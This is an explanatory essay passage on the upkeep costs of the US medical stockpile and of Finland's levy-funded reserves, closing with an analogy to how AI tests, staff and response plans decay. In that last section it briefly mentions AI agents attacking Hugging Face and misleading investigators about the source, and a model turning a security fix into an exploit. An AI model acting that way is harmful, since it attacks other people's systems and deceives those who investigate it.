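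This pause may not have broken the machines. The manufacturer recommends a service every two years, according to *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance* from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that runs the stockpile. If that interval also applied to the machines held in 2019, five months without maintenance should not have disabled a ventilator serviced on time. Some may already have been overdue for service, and others may only have lacked a recent inspection. A Vyaire executive said the machines his company saw were not fundamentally broken but had probably not been maintained.

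California reported that 170 of its ventilators arrived broken, while federal officials said that some machines had problems only with their external batteries. The distinction would matter little to a doctor with a patient who can't breathe. ASPR says a contractor now services every ventilator each year. ProPublica lists a $193 million maintenance contract with Agiliti, signed in July 2020, when the government was buying many more machines, each of which added to later maintenance bills.

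### How to work out the yearly bill

Suppose a government holds $10 billion of supplies that expire after ten years, and bought equal amounts in each of the past ten years. One-tenth of the stock expires every year, so replacements cost about $1 billion a year, not counting warehouses and staff.

If the finance ministry provides only $600 million a year, the stock loses $400 million of its value each year for ten years. It then stays at $6 billion, the yearly budget multiplied by the life of the goods, which is 40 per cent less than the $10 billion that officials may still quote.

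Buying the whole stockpile at once hides the replacement cost for longer. If the government spends all $10 billion in one emergency, everything expires together ten years later. Until then, a budget official could easily conclude that the stockpile costs almost nothing to keep. A later government then has to pay to replace all of it, probably when the emergency is no longer in the news and voters have little interest in preparation.

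At 85 cents each, the 3.5 billion respirators needed for a severe pandemic would have cost about $3 billion. If they lasted five years, replacing them would have cost about $600 million a year, the stockpile's entire budget, so a reserve of that size was unaffordable. Keeping 85 million in date would have cost about $14 million a year, but the government let that smaller reserve run down as well.

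### The American stockpile now

ASPR (2026) puts the stockpile's budget at $1 billion for fiscal 2026, up from $980 million the year before. In its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), ASPR requests $938 million for 2027, which it describes as flat because about $62 million of salaries and related costs would move to another budget line. Adjusted for inflation, the stockpile's budget was already higher in 2023 than in any year between 2010 and 2020, according to Kuiken and Gottron's figures.

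The stockpile's funding still falls far short of what ASPR says it needs. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that the stockpile will need $2.05 billion to $2.32 billion a year from 2027 to 2029. At $1 billion a year, it would be about $3.5 billion short over the three years. ASPR estimates a shortfall of $4.2 billion, but that is based on the $750 million that the president proposed for 2026, and Congress provided more.

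An agency's estimate of its own needs is likely to be high, and ASPR says it made this one without considering competing priorities. But part of the increase is hard to avoid, because up to 13 products developed with federal money are due to enter the stockpile by 2029, and each will need storage and replacement. If the government doesn't buy a product that has no other market, the maker may stop producing it, and the government would then lose what it paid to develop it.

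The stockpile's condition is harder to judge because its full contents are secret. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the stockpile held most of the recommended types of supplies but often not the recommended quantities. The health department spent nearly $5 billion of ordinary funds on supplies between 2015 and 2021, mostly against anthrax and smallpox. It spent another $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief money, mostly on ventilators and protective equipment. By 2024 the department had adopted the GAO's recommendations for tracking shortages and reporting them to Congress.

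ASPR says the stockpile meets or exceeds all its performance targets. The targets it describes cover accurate inventories, product recalls and trained staff, so the stockpile could meet them with only a tenth of the masks the country needs. If the masks bought in 2020 and 2021 also last about five years, they are expiring now, and the government must decide whether to replace them, as it did after 2009. The published budgets do not show how many it is replacing.

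A stockpile is also useful only if someone can receive the supplies. GAO later found that during COVID-19 and the mpox outbreak, states and other local authorities were unclear about how to request supplies and whom to ask. The 2027 budget request would cut ASPR's spending on health care readiness from $307 million to $30 million and end its main programme for preparing hospitals. These cuts could make the stockpile less useful even if its contents stayed the same.

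### Making stocks last longer

Drugs often last longer than their printed expiry dates suggest. *Expiration Dating Extension*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the Shelf-Life Extension Program began in 1986, after tests showed that some properly stored products stayed stable past their dates. Officials send samples from a batch to the FDA, which tests whether the batch is still good. Batches that pass gain 12 to 24 months at first, according to ASPR's *Inventory Overview*, and may gain more after later tests. Batches that fail are removed from the stockpile.

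In fiscal 1997 the Defense Department spent $172,000 on testing drugs and avoided $23 million in replacement costs, or about $134 saved per dollar spent, according to DVIDS's *Program Extends Drug Shelf-Life*. An encyclopedia article, *Shelf Life Extension Program*, attributes to the department a 2023 estimate of $1.3 billion in total savings. Over 37 years, that would average about $35 million a year, which is plausible given the 1997 figure.

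Those savings are the military's, and testing delays replacement but does not end the need for it. In the $10 billion example, extending the average life from ten years to twelve would cut the yearly replacement cost from $1 billion to about $833 million. A longer life would not help if the stock had been too small from the start. The stockpile submits only drugs that cost less to test than to replace, and as of 2023 state stockpiles could not take part in the programme.

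Rotation can avoid much more waste. The government pays a supplier to hold extra goods, and the supplier sells the oldest to its ordinary customers and replaces them with new ones. Nothing expires if those customers buy enough, but the stockpile needed more of some antibiotics than suppliers could sell in time. The health department ended all its rotation contracts in 2017, saying they either cost too much or did not meet other goals. It began signing them again during COVID-19, and by 2022 they made up about a tenth of the stockpile's contracts.

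The Federation of American Scientists recommends rotation for N95 respirators, which have a large ordinary market. How large a rotating reserve can be depends on yearly sales and on how much shelf life customers expect a mask to have left. If masks last five years and hospitals insist on at least two years before expiry, each mask can spend three years in the reserve. If suppliers sell 300 million masks a year through the reserve, it can hold 900 million. That is nearly nine times what the stockpile bought in 2006, but only about a quarter of the highest estimate of need. Rotation can't work for an anthrax antitoxin that nobody buys in a normal year.

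### Finland's levy and its masks

Finland relies on rotation far more. Its National Emergency Supply Agency, founded in 1993, looks after reserves of fuel, grain, medical supplies and industrial materials. Companies, rather than the government, store much of this. The law requires fuel importers and drug companies to hold reserves, and other firms store goods for the agency under contract. A company can sell last year's grain to a mill and replace it with the new harvest. The agency also brings companies in each industry together to plan for shortages, so it knows which ones to contact when a shortage begins.

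A small levy on electricity and fuel pays for Finland's reserves through a fund outside the annual state budget. A finance minister looking for quick savings therefore can't cut the reserves as easily as Congress cut the American stockpile. But the levy is a fixed amount per litre or kilowatt-hour, so inflation reduces what it buys, and revenue falls when Finns use less fuel.

In March 2020 Finland began sending protective equipment from its reserves to hospitals, while many other European governments were still searching for supplies. Some of the masks had expired. The agency's chief executive, Tomi Lounema, said that they were old but still worked. He may have been right, as many American drugs last past their labelled expiry dates. But Finland had a good system for rotating grain and fuel through ordinary trade, and the masks would have been newer if it had applied that system to them,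 which it evidently had not.

The agency then tried to buy more during a worldwide shortage. It spent about 10 million euros on deals with Finnish entrepreneurs who had little experience in medical supplies. When a large shipment arrived from China in April, tests found that the masks did not meet the standard for hospitals. Lounema resigned within days. American officials had also counted on buying masks once a crisis began. The Finnish purchase shows another way that plan can fail, because a buyer who takes the time to check a supplier may lose the goods to someone else.

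Finland keeps the size of many reserves secret, so outsiders can't say whether it met a larger share of its hospitals' needs than the United States did. Its experience does show that, as well as secure funding, a stockpile needs suppliers chosen before the emergency and someone to check expiry dates.

Finland has since given its reserves a wider purpose. In 2023 the European Commission chose Finland to host an EU reserve against chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies, with a grant of 242 million euros. In October 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Finland's entry into NATO, the Finnish government adopted new objectives that put more weight on preparing for war. The government that took office in 2023 also promised to rewrite the 1992 law behind the system. Larger reserves will mean more stock to replace, so the agency will need a larger levy or another source of money.

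### What decays in an AI defence

A test of an AI model has no expiry date, but it stops being useful when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers call this saturation. A test can be saturated for one country's models and still be useful for another's. By July 2026, AISI's 32-step simulated attack left little room to distinguish a strong American model from a stronger one, but it still worked well for Kimi K3, which got only about halfway through on average.

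If the hardest task in a new test is eight times as long as the longest that models can already do, they will reach it after three doublings. That would take roughly 14 months at AISI's February 2026 estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, or two years at the slower rate it had estimated in November. Models released in April beat both trends, so the test may last less than 14 months.

Replacing a test is also harder than replacing a mask, because a new test has to be more difficult than the old one, while a new mask can be identical. Even AISI has few long tasks. Tests based on public code can fail because a model remembers the answers, as Irregular found with GLM-5.3.

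Staff replacement needs can be calculated in the same way as those of a stockpile. If specialists stay for three years on average, a team of 40 needs about 13 new people a year to stay the same size, and more if newcomers take months to train. CISA lost nearly 30 per cent of its staff in a year, but political decisions caused much of that fall, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly people who stay lose their skills.

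Some outdated details in a response plan are easy to correct. For example, a contact list from early 2025 would give the American testing centre a name that has since changed twice. A plan that allows a month to install security fixes is a more serious problem, since the Firefox result showed that a model can turn a fix into an attack before users receive it. A plan that assumes a foreign attacker could also mislead investigators, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents showed.

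AI tests probably decay faster than masks, since a demanding test may last a year or two and a mask about five. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is inconclusive on whether skills and plans also decay faster. Measuring their decay would require putting the same team and plan through the same kind of attack every few months, using newer models each time, much as the FDA retests one batch of a drug. RAND repeated its crisis exercises with different players to learn which tools they wanted, not to measure how quickly a trained team got worse.

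Faster decay does not necessarily mean higher upkeep costs. Suppose a set of tests costs $5 million to build and lasts one year. Replacing it would cost $5 million a year, about a third of what it would have cost to keep 85 million masks in date. Some AI defences also decay slowly. A hospital's offline backup protects its records from a new model about as well as from an old one, if staff keep it current and practise restoring from it.

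A ministry could test its response plans much as the drug-testing programme tests drugs. Every few months, its staff could run a plan against the strongest model they can obtain, keep the parts that still work and rewrite the rest. If a foreign laboratory kept a stronger model to itself, the staff might not learn that their plan had stopped working until they received an intelligence report or suffered an attack.
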